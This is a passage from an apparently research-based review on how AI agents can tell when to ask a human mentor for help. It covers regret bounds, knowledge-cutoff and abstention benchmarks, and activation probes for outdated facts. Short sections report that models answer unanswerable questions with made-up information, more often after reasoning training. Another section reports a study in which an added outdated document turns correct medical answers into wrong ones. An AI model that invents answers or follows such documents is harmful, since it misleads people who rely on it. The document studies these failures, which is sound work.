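The number of sections must suit the number of questions. With a million sections, each risk would be so small that even an agent wrong at every step would have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

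### When rare questions are enough

In that construction, the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern. The positive theorem instead assumes that the agent is given a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. One measure of such a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of answers. Policies of the form "immediately pay refunds up to a certain amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such limit would delay a €20 refund but immediately pay a €50 one.

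A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the inputs are spread out enough that an adversary can't concentrate them on the hardest cases. If the adversary can choose any inputs, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition based on how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make.

The algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard method that gives every candidate policy a weight. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the reply, which keeps the number of mistakes low. The second part is a familiarity check. Before taking the action Hedge proposes, the agent looks for a similar input for which the mentor chose the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none. When it does find one, local generalization limits the extra risk to L times the distance between the two inputs, so any single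 mistake adds little risk.

If n numbers describe each input, the number of mistakes over T steps grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+1)), while the extra risk of each one shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+1)). Their product, the total regret, shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). With one number per input and a million steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes with an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 each, for a total regret of 1%. It asks about 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps.

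The result is much weaker when the inputs are more complicated. With ten numbers per input, the same formulas give a total regret of about 0.5, and the agent asks on 72% of the steps. Describing an office task would take far more than ten numbers. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but it doesn't provide a practical schedule for asking. Some of the same researchers have since tested related ideas in games.

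### Actions with lasting effects

This theorem compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, but in practice an agent's actions also affect its later inputs. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example with two environments. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it falls into a trap and gets 0 from then on. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot safely find out by itself.

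Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to an advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best plan for it. But it takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take that action too, and otherwise it delegates the step.

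If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's limit on total regret grows 1,000-fold, while the limit on the number of delegations grows only tenfold. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can do better than its advisor, who needs to be safe but can be mediocre.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds. Their agent takes the most probable worlds until they cover a chosen share β of its belief, such as 95%, and then follows the plan that does best in the worst of those worlds. It asks the mentor for help when acting as the mentor would seems likely to earn clearly more than this cautious plan, or when every plan is worthless in the worst case. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero.

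Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody needs to describe the event to the agent, as long as a program of limited complexity could detect it. The agent's list of worlds includes a twin of the real one that is identical until the event happens but gives no reward afterwards, so the agent can't rule out the twin before the event. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds that the agent considers, and causing the event looks worthless to it.

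The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent assigned to the twin at the start. If w is 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999.

Both methods need their initial list of hypotheses to include one that correctly describes the real world. Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and Cohen and Hutter's agent needs calculations that are infeasible in general.

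The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues replaces the list of worlds with local generalization and allows infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so an agent that ruins its situation gets no credit for acting as well as possible afterwards. The proof divides regret into the reward lost by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same state and the reward lost by ending up in worse states. An agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor keeps both losses small.

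Total regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, again without constants and logarithms, the bound is about 32,000 questions if each input is one number and 530,000 if each input is ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between states, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. The results of Fang and colleagues suggest that no such detector exists for all situations.

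*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask and can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1 but can lead to an unlimited loss, while abstaining always gives 0. The policy works well for the most familiar input, and its reward changes gradually as inputs get further from that one. If the inputs all come from one fixed distribution, a cautious agent can learn where the policy is safe by trying it only where the possible loss is tolerable.

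If every input is very far from familiar, no agent can be sure of learning whether its policy works everywhere or is disastrous. Abstaining yields no information about the policy, and trying it even once risks an enormous loss. Abstaining forever avoids that loss but may mean giving up a reward at every step. After a change that made every input unfamiliar, an agent could therefore stay safe only by never acting, which would make it useless.

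### When the mentor's answer changes

A structural break can also change the mentor's answer without changing the inputs. Suppose in March the agent asks about a letter requesting an €80 refund, and the manager tells it to pay at once. In April the manager decides to review all refunds above €50 before they go out. An identical letter then arrives. Its distance from the March letter is zero, so the familiarity check does not flag it and the agent may pay without asking.

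The theorem assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy, but the manager has changed policies. Local generalization also fails if the agent relies on replies from before the change. It should limit the extra risk of reusing the March reply to L times zero, which is zero for any L, but the risk is now greater than zero.

Plaut and colleagues allow payoffs to vary over time, but they note that the fixed mentor policy limits how much. If the world changes and the mentor doesn't notice, the agent can match the mentor perfectly and have no regret while both cause a catastrophe. If the mentor notices and acts differently, the guarantee no longer applies.

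Cohen and Hutter's framework is more flexible. They point out that an action the mentor once took may no longer be safe if the environment changes, and their list of possible worlds can include ones that change on a particular date. But the agent must have given the right world some probability beforehand, and there are so many possible dates and changes that most would get very little. An agent pessimistic enough to guard against them all would probably ask about many routine actions.

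Plaut and colleagues' agent would eventually learn of the manager's new rule, because Hedge sometimes asks about familiar inputs too. But Hedge never discards old evidence, so if the rule changed halfway through a million steps, the new rule would need about half a million steps to catch up with the support for the old one. CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting its total to zero.

One possible fix is for the agent to run CUSUM on the mentor's replies and start learning from scratch when too many contradict its predictions. With the rates from the chatbot example, the alarm would come after about 80 replies. An agent that asks on one step in ten would get that many in 800 steps, but one that had cut back to one step in 1,000 would need 80,000 steps. So if breaks can happen at any time, an agent has to keep asking at some steady rate, even about cases it seems to have mastered.

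## Question-and-answer tests of whether models know where their knowledge ends

The theory doesn't show how well existing models judge the limits of their knowledge. The most direct way to find out is to ask them about facts that changed, or first became known, on a date researchers can check. This requires knowing when a model's knowledge ends, which is hard to establish.

### Why a cutoff is not a single date

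A company usually declares one cutoff date for a model, but the training data rarely contain much about the last few months before it, because people go on writing about an event for years. Suppose a governor leaves office three months before the cutoff, after eight years in the post. The successor's name is in the data, but the old governor's name appears far more often.

Old copies of documents add to the problem. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source actually ends. They measured how well a model predicted versions of the same material from different dates, since the version it predicts best shows how recent its knowledge is. Effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the reported ones, and one model could have different effective cutoffs for different sources. They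 traced this to the training data, because recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old material and the software meant to remove repeated documents misses many of them.

Later training can also add newer material. After the first and largest stage, companies train a model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its replies. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a declared cutoff may cover only the first stage, so ratings collected afterwards can leak a little information about later events.

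Models' medical knowledge seems to fade gradually. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models about clinical guidelines that had replaced older ones. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that guidelines that have been out longer appear more often in the training data because doctors and researchers have had more time to cite them.

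### Locating the cutoff with dated news

News questions show clearer breaks. Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench, the test whose drops in score they used to locate cutoffs, by sampling about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and having a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then manually selected only the questions whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted, about seven for each week of news. For example, a question about the date of an actor's death would qualify, but not one about the date of a public holiday.

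The instructions told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters. The table gives some of the results, which date from late 2025.

| Model | Cutoff declared by the company | Cutoff given by the model | Drops in score | Questions declined after the last drop |
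|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 | 46% |
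| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gives its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its score drops. Yet it declined only 32% of the questions about events after the drop, and its average score on that period was 0.19 out of 2, so most of its answers there were wrong. Making the model ask for help about anything after its stated cutoff would therefore produce many needless requests about 2022, while letting it decide when to decline would produce many invented answers about 2024.

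The two Gemma models have the same declared cutoff, but the smaller one's score dropped four months earlier. It also scored much lower on events before the drop (0.36, compared with 1.11 for the larger model in its best period). The effective cutoff therefore seems to depend on both what was in a model's data and how much of it the model retained.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that this may reflect separate stages of training, the first ending in early 2023 and a later one adding a limited amount of newer material. That may be right, but the scores of at least 11 models from nine companies first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training then. A change in the web data they all use, or in the difficulty of the questions,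 would explain the coincidence better.

An "I don't know" earns no credit, so if a model has learned to decline questions about events after a certain date, its score will drop at that date even if it knows about some later events. This could be why Gemini 2.5 Flash's last drop comes seven months before its declared cutoff. If the goal is for a model to decide when to ask a person, a drop caused by refusals is much less worrying than one caused by wrong answers.

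### How far to trust a stated cutoff

Paleka and colleagues were interested in cutoffs because researchers often test a model's forecasting ability on past events, which is fair only if the events happened after the model's knowledge ended. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting, which was consistent with its October 2023 cutoff. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the occasion, a summit in San Francisco.

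The model may have known about the meeting and learned in training to behave as if it did not. But Paleka and colleagues warn that the press was already discussing a visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date. Either way, one sentence in the instructions changed what the model would answer. A model's statements about its cutoff are partly a learned habit, which a developer can alter without changing what the model knows.

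Models get some recent knowledge from their instructions. The hidden instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot, whose knowledge cutoff was November 2024, reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. A model given this fact can name the president correctly even if its knowledge of the rest of the government is out of date.

Paleka and colleagues recommend allowing a margin of a few months after the declared cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a firm upper limit unless someone updates the instructions. This suits forecasting tests, which need the latest date the model could know anything about. But a model deciding whether to ask for help needs to know when its knowledge starts to become unreliable, and for Claude Sonnet 4 that may be two years before the declared cutoff.

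*LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, the study that found Llama-3.3 overclaiming for seven quarters, does not rely on any stated date. It tests separately whether a model knows each of 2,226 facts and whether it claims to, which reveals both overclaiming and underclaiming.

### Questions about impossible dates

Another kind of test uses questions about times for which no answer can exist. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) includes questions about who was president of the United States in 1712, before the country existed, and who will be president in 2050. The only correct reply is "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that reply for 98% of the impossible past dates and 99% of the future ones, while Meta's small Llama 3 8B did so for 62% and 2%. Both models were released by the end of 2024.

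*MINED* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with similar questions about pictures, such as which club the footballer in a photograph will play for in 2075. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer 97% of the questions about the future and 80% of those about the past. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined 91% and 65%, respectively.

Zhu and colleagues found that most models were better at declining questions about impossible past dates than about future ones, whereas Jiang and colleagues found a slight advantage for future dates. Both attribute their result to models being more confident in declining questions about dates that never appeared in their training data. Because the same explanation is given for opposite results, it is little help in predicting how another model will behave.

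Success on questions with impossible dates is weak evidence that a model can handle ordinary outdated knowledge. Jiang and colleagues also asked which club the person in a photograph currently plays for, and similar questions about companies, countries and universities. They worded each question four ways and counted the model as up to date if any of the four replies contained the latest answer. Even so, GPT-4.1 was up to date on only 28% of the items and gave an outdated answer on 54%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, declined more than 99% of the questions with impossible dates but gave outdated answers to 57% of the questions about current facts.

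A question about 2075 is obviously beyond a model's knowledge. A question about what is "currently" true may be too, but its wording doesn't make that obvious. A model can therefore learn to decline questions with strange dates without learning anything about which of its beliefs are likely to be out of date.

### Questions about things that do not exist

A model may have trouble telling a product launched after its cutoff from one that doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested how models respond to 62,411 invented terms and names. They made these by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", and removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Since the concepts don't exist, any explanation of one is made up.

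The models did much better when asked directly whether something existed. Across six widely used open models, the rate of invention was 16% for questions about existence and 33% for questions about meaning, which presuppose that the thing exists. When asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, Google's Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

Newer models were not clearly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, wrongly accepted that 3% of a sample of invented terms existed, but made up meanings for 33% of them when asked what they meant. The figures were 7% and 37% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6% and 42% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, both from 2026. When asked about the meaning of invented names of events, works and places, Gemini 3.6 Flash made something up 31% of the time, about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

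People who ask about a new product usually assume it exists, so their questions resemble the kind that most often led models to make things up. One possible safeguard, which Jung and Gonen did not test, is to have the model check whether it has any record of the product before it answers.

Some of the best scores probably reflect general caution. The three models that most often declined to answer questions about invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more often on common real ones. Such caution would lead to more needless requests for help.

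Jung and Gonen found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts predicted its behaviour on rare real ones fairly well. The rates of declining to answer had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 between invented and common concepts. A newly launched product is at least as unfamiliar as a rare concept, so the results probably carry over to new things. But while a model can correctly say that an invented concept doesn't exist, if asked about a product released last month it should instead say that it has no record of it and look it up or ask. The test gives equal credit to both replies, so a model that flatly denies recent developments could still score highly. Some deployed systems have denied such developments even when given the date.

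### Current and outdated medical advice

Guan and colleagues' TempoMed-Bench tests models for obsolete beliefs, unlike questions about impossible dates and invented names. The researchers searched more than 23,000 medical papers for guidelines that the issuing organisation had revised, and turned the differences between versions into 721 multiple-choice questions. The options for each question are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

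| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong answer | "I don't know" | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

These scores date from the first half of 2026, but the models are older. When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it was about five times as likely to choose the outdated one as one of the other two, so its errors mostly came from outdated beliefs rather than random guesses. It rarely chose the option of saying that it didn't know.

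GPT-4o answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions. It gave outdated advice half as often as GPT-5, but it also gave current advice much less often. Among valid replies other than "I don't know", 83% of GPT-4o's were current, compared with 80% of GPT-5's. In selective prediction terms, GPT-4o had far lower coverage but only slightly lower selective risk. The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-4o may know less about medicine, but it suggests that GPT-4o was not particularly good at declining the questions it would have got wrong.

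The current guidelines in the test date from 2008 to 2026, and GPT-5's reported cutoff is September 2024. Many of the revisions must therefore predate the cutoff, so checking against the cutoff date would probably miss some outdated answers.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether models can identify when a piece of advice applied. For guidelines with exactly two versions, they asked the model, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether it agreed with the old and new recommendations according to the guideline then in force. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one in the right year in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers changed erratically from year to year. A model that can't identify when its advice came into force has little basis for recognizing that the advice may since have expired.

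Looking up the guidelines did not reliably help. Among valid replies, GPT-5 chose the current advice about 80% of the time without search tools, 85% with one set of tools and 77% with another. In one failed case, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved other web pages, and Guan and colleagues attribute its wrong answer to the conflict between them. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave models an outdated passage along with a question about the present. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. Conflicting sources on a matter as serious as treatment are a good reason for a model to show both to a doctor instead of choosing one.

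### Outdated information in AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench covers a wider range of reasons to decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and grouped these questions into six kinds: questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intentions. The datasets also include answerable questions, to test whether a model declines too often. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human judgments on 88% of a sample.

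The best average recall was 0.71, for Qwen2.5 32B, followed by 0.69 for GPT-4o. Even these two models answered more than a quarter of the questions they should have declined. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1's recall was 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

To test how models handle outdated information, Kirichenko and colleagues used FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs. They compared its versions from 28 October and 18 December 2024, and treated the questions whose answers had changed as ones a model should decline. Models that were more accurate in general tended to decline these questions less often. This may be because a model that has learned more facts is more likely to have learned the old answer.

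The seven-week window makes the results hard to interpret for older models. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023. If an office changed hands in March 2024, both versions of FreshQA would list the new holder, so the test would treat the question as answerable and penalize GPT-4o for sensibly declining to answer. Under the judge's instructions, an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the cutoff also counts as an abstention. A model could therefore do well by adding the same disclaimer to every question about current affairs, without knowing which answers had changed.

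A more basic limit is that all these tests can only show how a model behaves after a known change, because someone must notice the change, date it and write down the new answer before a question can cover it. Few people would think to write such a question about a manager's new refund rule. Developers can also train models on the kinds of question that existing tests contain. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the training data for one family of models they tested included the training portion of one of their 20 datasets. A good score may then mean that a model has learned to recognise typical test questions, and it gives little assurance about how the model would handle a new kind of structural break.

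### Reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues got their most surprising result by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had made them from. Reasoning models learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on questions to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
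| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points but lowered recall by 20 to 28, or 24 on average. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, where such models do best. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed essential information from a problem, the reasoning models often made it up and solved the problem anyway.

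The likely cause is the reward, because developers often train these models on problems with a definite answer that a program can check. A model gets credit for being right and none for recognising that a problem has no answer. One series of models, released at successive stages of training, offers some support for this explanation. At 8 billion parameters, average recall rose from 0.43 to 0.53 after training on people's preferences between replies, then slipped to 0.51 after training on checkable problems. At 70 billion parameters, it rose from 0.57 to 0.67, then slipped to 0.66. These declines are much smaller than the 24-point average, so the effect must depend heavily on how developers train the model.

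Longer reasoning sometimes helps. Jung and Gonen found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B explained the meaning of 55% of invented terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at its medium one, counting only attempts that reached a final answer. But when Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose while its recall stayed the same or fell.

Instructions describing when a model should decline recovered some of the loss. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with few additional needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, because the reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. Counting those doubts as abstentions would catch more unanswerable questions, but it would also flag more answerable ones, especially with s1.1, whose training encourages it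 to keep rechecking its work. Other researchers have looked for a more reliable signal in the model's internal activity.

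## Measurements inside models: a signal for outdated facts

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer of its network before it produces the next word. Activations can hold information that doesn't appear in the model's answer. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier trained on activations, called a drift probe, could predict whether a fact had changed since the model's training cutoff.

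### Questions with dated answers

Elbadry and colleagues used 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of the four kinds mentioned earlier, such as who heads a government or owns a company. The dates come from a 27 April 2026 copy of Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Each question is about a particular year between 2010 and 2026, and they left out years in which the answer changed partway through.

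A question about a given year counts as drifted for a model if the person or company that is the right answer for that year took over after the model's cutoff. Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, so the question of who governs the state in 2024 is drifted for Llama-2, whose cutoff is September 2022, but not for Mistral 7B, whose cutoff is September 2023.

The label depends on the dates, not on the model's reply, so drifted questions include ones the model answers with an invented name. Llama-2 answered most drifted questions this way. It named someone with no record of holding the post 864 times and a former holder 355 times.

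### Training the probe

If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

score = σ(w · h + b),

where w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that drifted questions score high and the others low. The activations come from the point where the model begins its answer.

Elbadry and colleagues trained each probe on about 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about the same fact on one side of the split, so a probe couldn't do well by memorising that Pennsylvania has a new governor. They also restricted both training and testing to years after the cutoff, to remove the clue that the year gives. The table shows how much difference this restriction made.

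| Model | Training cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The average falls from 0.96 to 0.87. The three models with the latest cutoffs have the lowest scores, perhaps because fewer facts had changed by April 2026, which left the probes less to learn from. People mostly use models within a year or two of the cutoff, so the lower scores may better predict how a probe would perform in practice.

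Probes can easily pick up features of the question instead of the model's knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether its answers would be right. On a set of dated questions, the probes were at most 3 percentage points more accurate than a classifier given only features such as the question's year, subject and expected difficulty.

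### Why other detectors miss the change

Methods that use only the model's output did little better than guessing on the same questions. Even semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.54. A model that has stored an outdated name tends to give that name every time, so its answers look reliable.

Access to the activations was also not enough without training on examples of changed facts, which mattered most. Three earlier methods that use activations to estimate whether an answer is true or uncertain averaged 0.53 to 0.56, while a small neural network trained on the drift labels reached 0.82.

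Elbadry and colleagues then asked whether the drift signal is separate from the signals for correctness and uncertainty. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the angle between two directions shows how much they overlap. The drift direction was within about five degrees of perpendicular to each of the other two (cosine at most 0.08).

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. The correctness and uncertainty probes were also nearly perpendicular to each other, with cosines of at most 0.15, yet their scores were correlated, with coefficients from −0.13 to −0.40.

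Removing directions is a better test. To remove a direction u of length 1, one subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (u · h)u.

The drift probe does not appear to depend on the correctness and uncertainty signals. Removing both directions and training a new probe on what was left changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. Removing ten correctness directions, one after another, changed it by at most 0.006, and removing ten uncertainty directions changed it by at most 0.005.

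The signals are partly related. Elbadry and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for drifted questions and for other questions. It overlapped with the corresponding differences for correctness and uncertainty, with absolute cosines of 0.09 to 0.60. Some overlap is expected, because models get most drifted questions wrong. The removal test shows that a linear probe can find information about drift beyond what the other two directions contain, which helps explain why a threshold on confidence lets so many outdated answers through. The test doesn't rule out that a more complex measure of uncertainty would catch more of them.

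### The same prompt in two models

A probe might respond to a feature of the question that correlates with change, such as how famous the organisation is. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs, so each fact had drifted for the earlier model but not for the later one. Across 12 pairs, the chance that the earlier model had the higher drift score was between 97.5% and 99.8%. It was 99.2% even for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart.

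Fixed features of the prompt can't produce this result, but the probes may simply be responding to how late the year in the question is relative to each model's cutoff. The year is always later relative to the earlier model's cutoff, so this alone would give that model higher scores. Each model also has its own probe, so the two scores may not be on the same scale.

Other results are evidence against the simpler explanation. When the researchers deleted words that indicate time from the prompts, the average AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.88. This small drop also matters for ordinary use, where people seldom mention a date. Rewording the questions or adding typing errors changed the AUROC by 0.034 on average.

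The probes also distinguished between two kinds of wrong answer in which a model names a former holder of a post. When the post had not changed hands since the model's cutoff, the average drift score before conversion by σ was negative in all six models. When the post had changed hands, the average was positive in all six, so the probes do more than recognise an old name.

### How often the fact used to change

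The strongest alternative to the drift probe is the turnover formula, which uses no measurements from inside the model. On the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula's AUROC was 0.709, higher than that of any method based on confidence, correctness or consistency. The drift probe reached 0.905 on the same questions.

The probe also outperformed the formula within each kind of fact, so it wasn't just separating football coaches, who change often, from company chairs. For heads of government, the probe scored 0.93 and the formula 0.79. For owners, the scores were 0.81 and 0.65. On the remaining 8% of questions, where the formula can do no better than chance, the probe's AUROC was 0.777.

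If a model contains a sign of an event that happened after its training, some later material may have entered the training data, since cutoffs are rarely exact. Otherwise, the signal has to be a kind of forecast. In September 2022, for example, it was public knowledge that Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, was in his second term, that the state allows only two in a row, and that voters would choose a successor in November. The turnover formula uses none of this, but a model trained on the news could have learned it.

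Earlier work fits this reading. *MuLan* (2024) reports that classifiers can fairly easily use a model's activations to distinguish facts that may change from facts that can't. *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a classifier of this kind that triggers a search when a question is time-sensitive, whether or not the answer has changed. The drift probe has to make finer distinctions, because all the facts in its test can change, but it could still be estimating how likely a change was, using more clues than the formula does. Elbadry and colleagues did not compare the probe with a forecaster that used terms of office and planned elections.

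The distinction matters for structural breaks because a forecast can help with a retirement or a scheduled election, but it will give little warning of a change that nobody expected when the training data were written.

### Whether the model uses the signal

The models gave outdated answers even though their activations contained the signal. To find out why, Elbadry and colleagues measured how much each layer's fact-retrieval component added to the score of the chosen word. The pattern from layer to layer was almost the same for outdated names as for invented ones, with an average correlation of 0.94 across the six models. Yet a separate probe could tell the two kinds of answer apart with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The difference in the activations therefore barely shows in the output.

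They next changed the activations directly. For questions about heads of government, they subtracted the average activations for correct answers from the average for outdated ones. This gives a steering direction, which researchers can add to the activations or remove from them to see how the answers change.

Removing the signal had little effect on the models' answers. None of 300 changed in Llama-2, and between 4% and 9% changed in the three other models tested. Adding the signal had a clear effect on the scores that determine the next word. In Llama-2, the outdated name's score fell by 3.50 and the current name's rose by 0.03. In Gemma 2 9B, the outdated name's score fell by 6.51 and the current name's rose by 4.04.

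Adding the direction lowered the scores of correct answers as well as outdated ones, so it may not be a good way to correct outdated answers. It seems to affect the relative scores of possible names, whether or not the fact has changed. The models hardly depend on the direction in normal operation, although they can respond to it when someone amplifies it.

The steering direction also differs from the drift probe's direction. The average cosine between them was 0.063, and they shared less than 2% of their variance in every model. Removing the steering direction therefore shows that models make little use of that direction, but it can't show whether they use the information the probe picks up. Elbadry and colleagues' conclusion that models store the result of the competition without using it to produce the answer is plausible, but it goes further than this result.

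Turning an internal signal into a refusal is difficult. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations towards refusal on questions it had answered with made-up facts. Most replies then began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. Making the model start its replies with the same opening words, without changing its activations, worked equally well.

### Using the probe to decide what to check

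A developer can avoid this difficulty by leaving the model unchanged and having other software act on the probe's score. Elbadry and colleagues simulated such a system, which ranked the test questions by a warning score, looked up the top 20% in the dated records, and kept the model's answers to the rest. The table shows the share of outdated facts that each score caught.

| Warning score | All questions | Fact had changed before the cutoff | No earlier change |
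|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Entropy of the first word | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| Turnover formula | 49% | 52% | 20% |
| Drift probe | 63% | 64% | 48% |

A correctness probe trained the same way caught only 29%. Entropy did better than expected from its AUROC of about 0.5. This is possible because AUROC covers the whole ranking, while this test covers only the top fifth.

The last column is the most relevant to structural breaks, because it covers facts that had been stable until the cutoff. For them, the probe was only 4 percentage points better than entropy, which needs no training. These facts make up 8% of the questions, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the probe outperforms entropy mainly on facts that have changed before.

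The drift probe improved overall accuracy modestly. When 20% of the answers were checked, the system was right 76.5% of the time if it used the probe to choose which ones, 73.0% if it used entropy and 71.7% if it chose at random. With entropy, 29% of the answers had to be checked to match the accuracy reached with the probe.

In a second test, Elbadry and colleagues compared the probe with existing methods for deciding when a model should search. They counted only questions for which the model had named a real holder, past or present. At the same 20% limit, the probe caught an average of 66% of the outdated answers across four models, compared with 34% for the best of the other methods. The margin varied from 84% against 38% in Qwen2.5 to 54% against 46% in Llama 3.1.

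The simulation assumed that every lookup returns the right answer, but a lookup can also return outdated advice. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took medical questions that models had answered correctly and added a document containing advice that had since been replaced. Llama 3.1 8B then got 30% of them wrong and Qwen2.5 7B got 37% wrong, although nothing in the prompt told them to trust the document. A false alarm from the probe can therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one, as well as waste a search.

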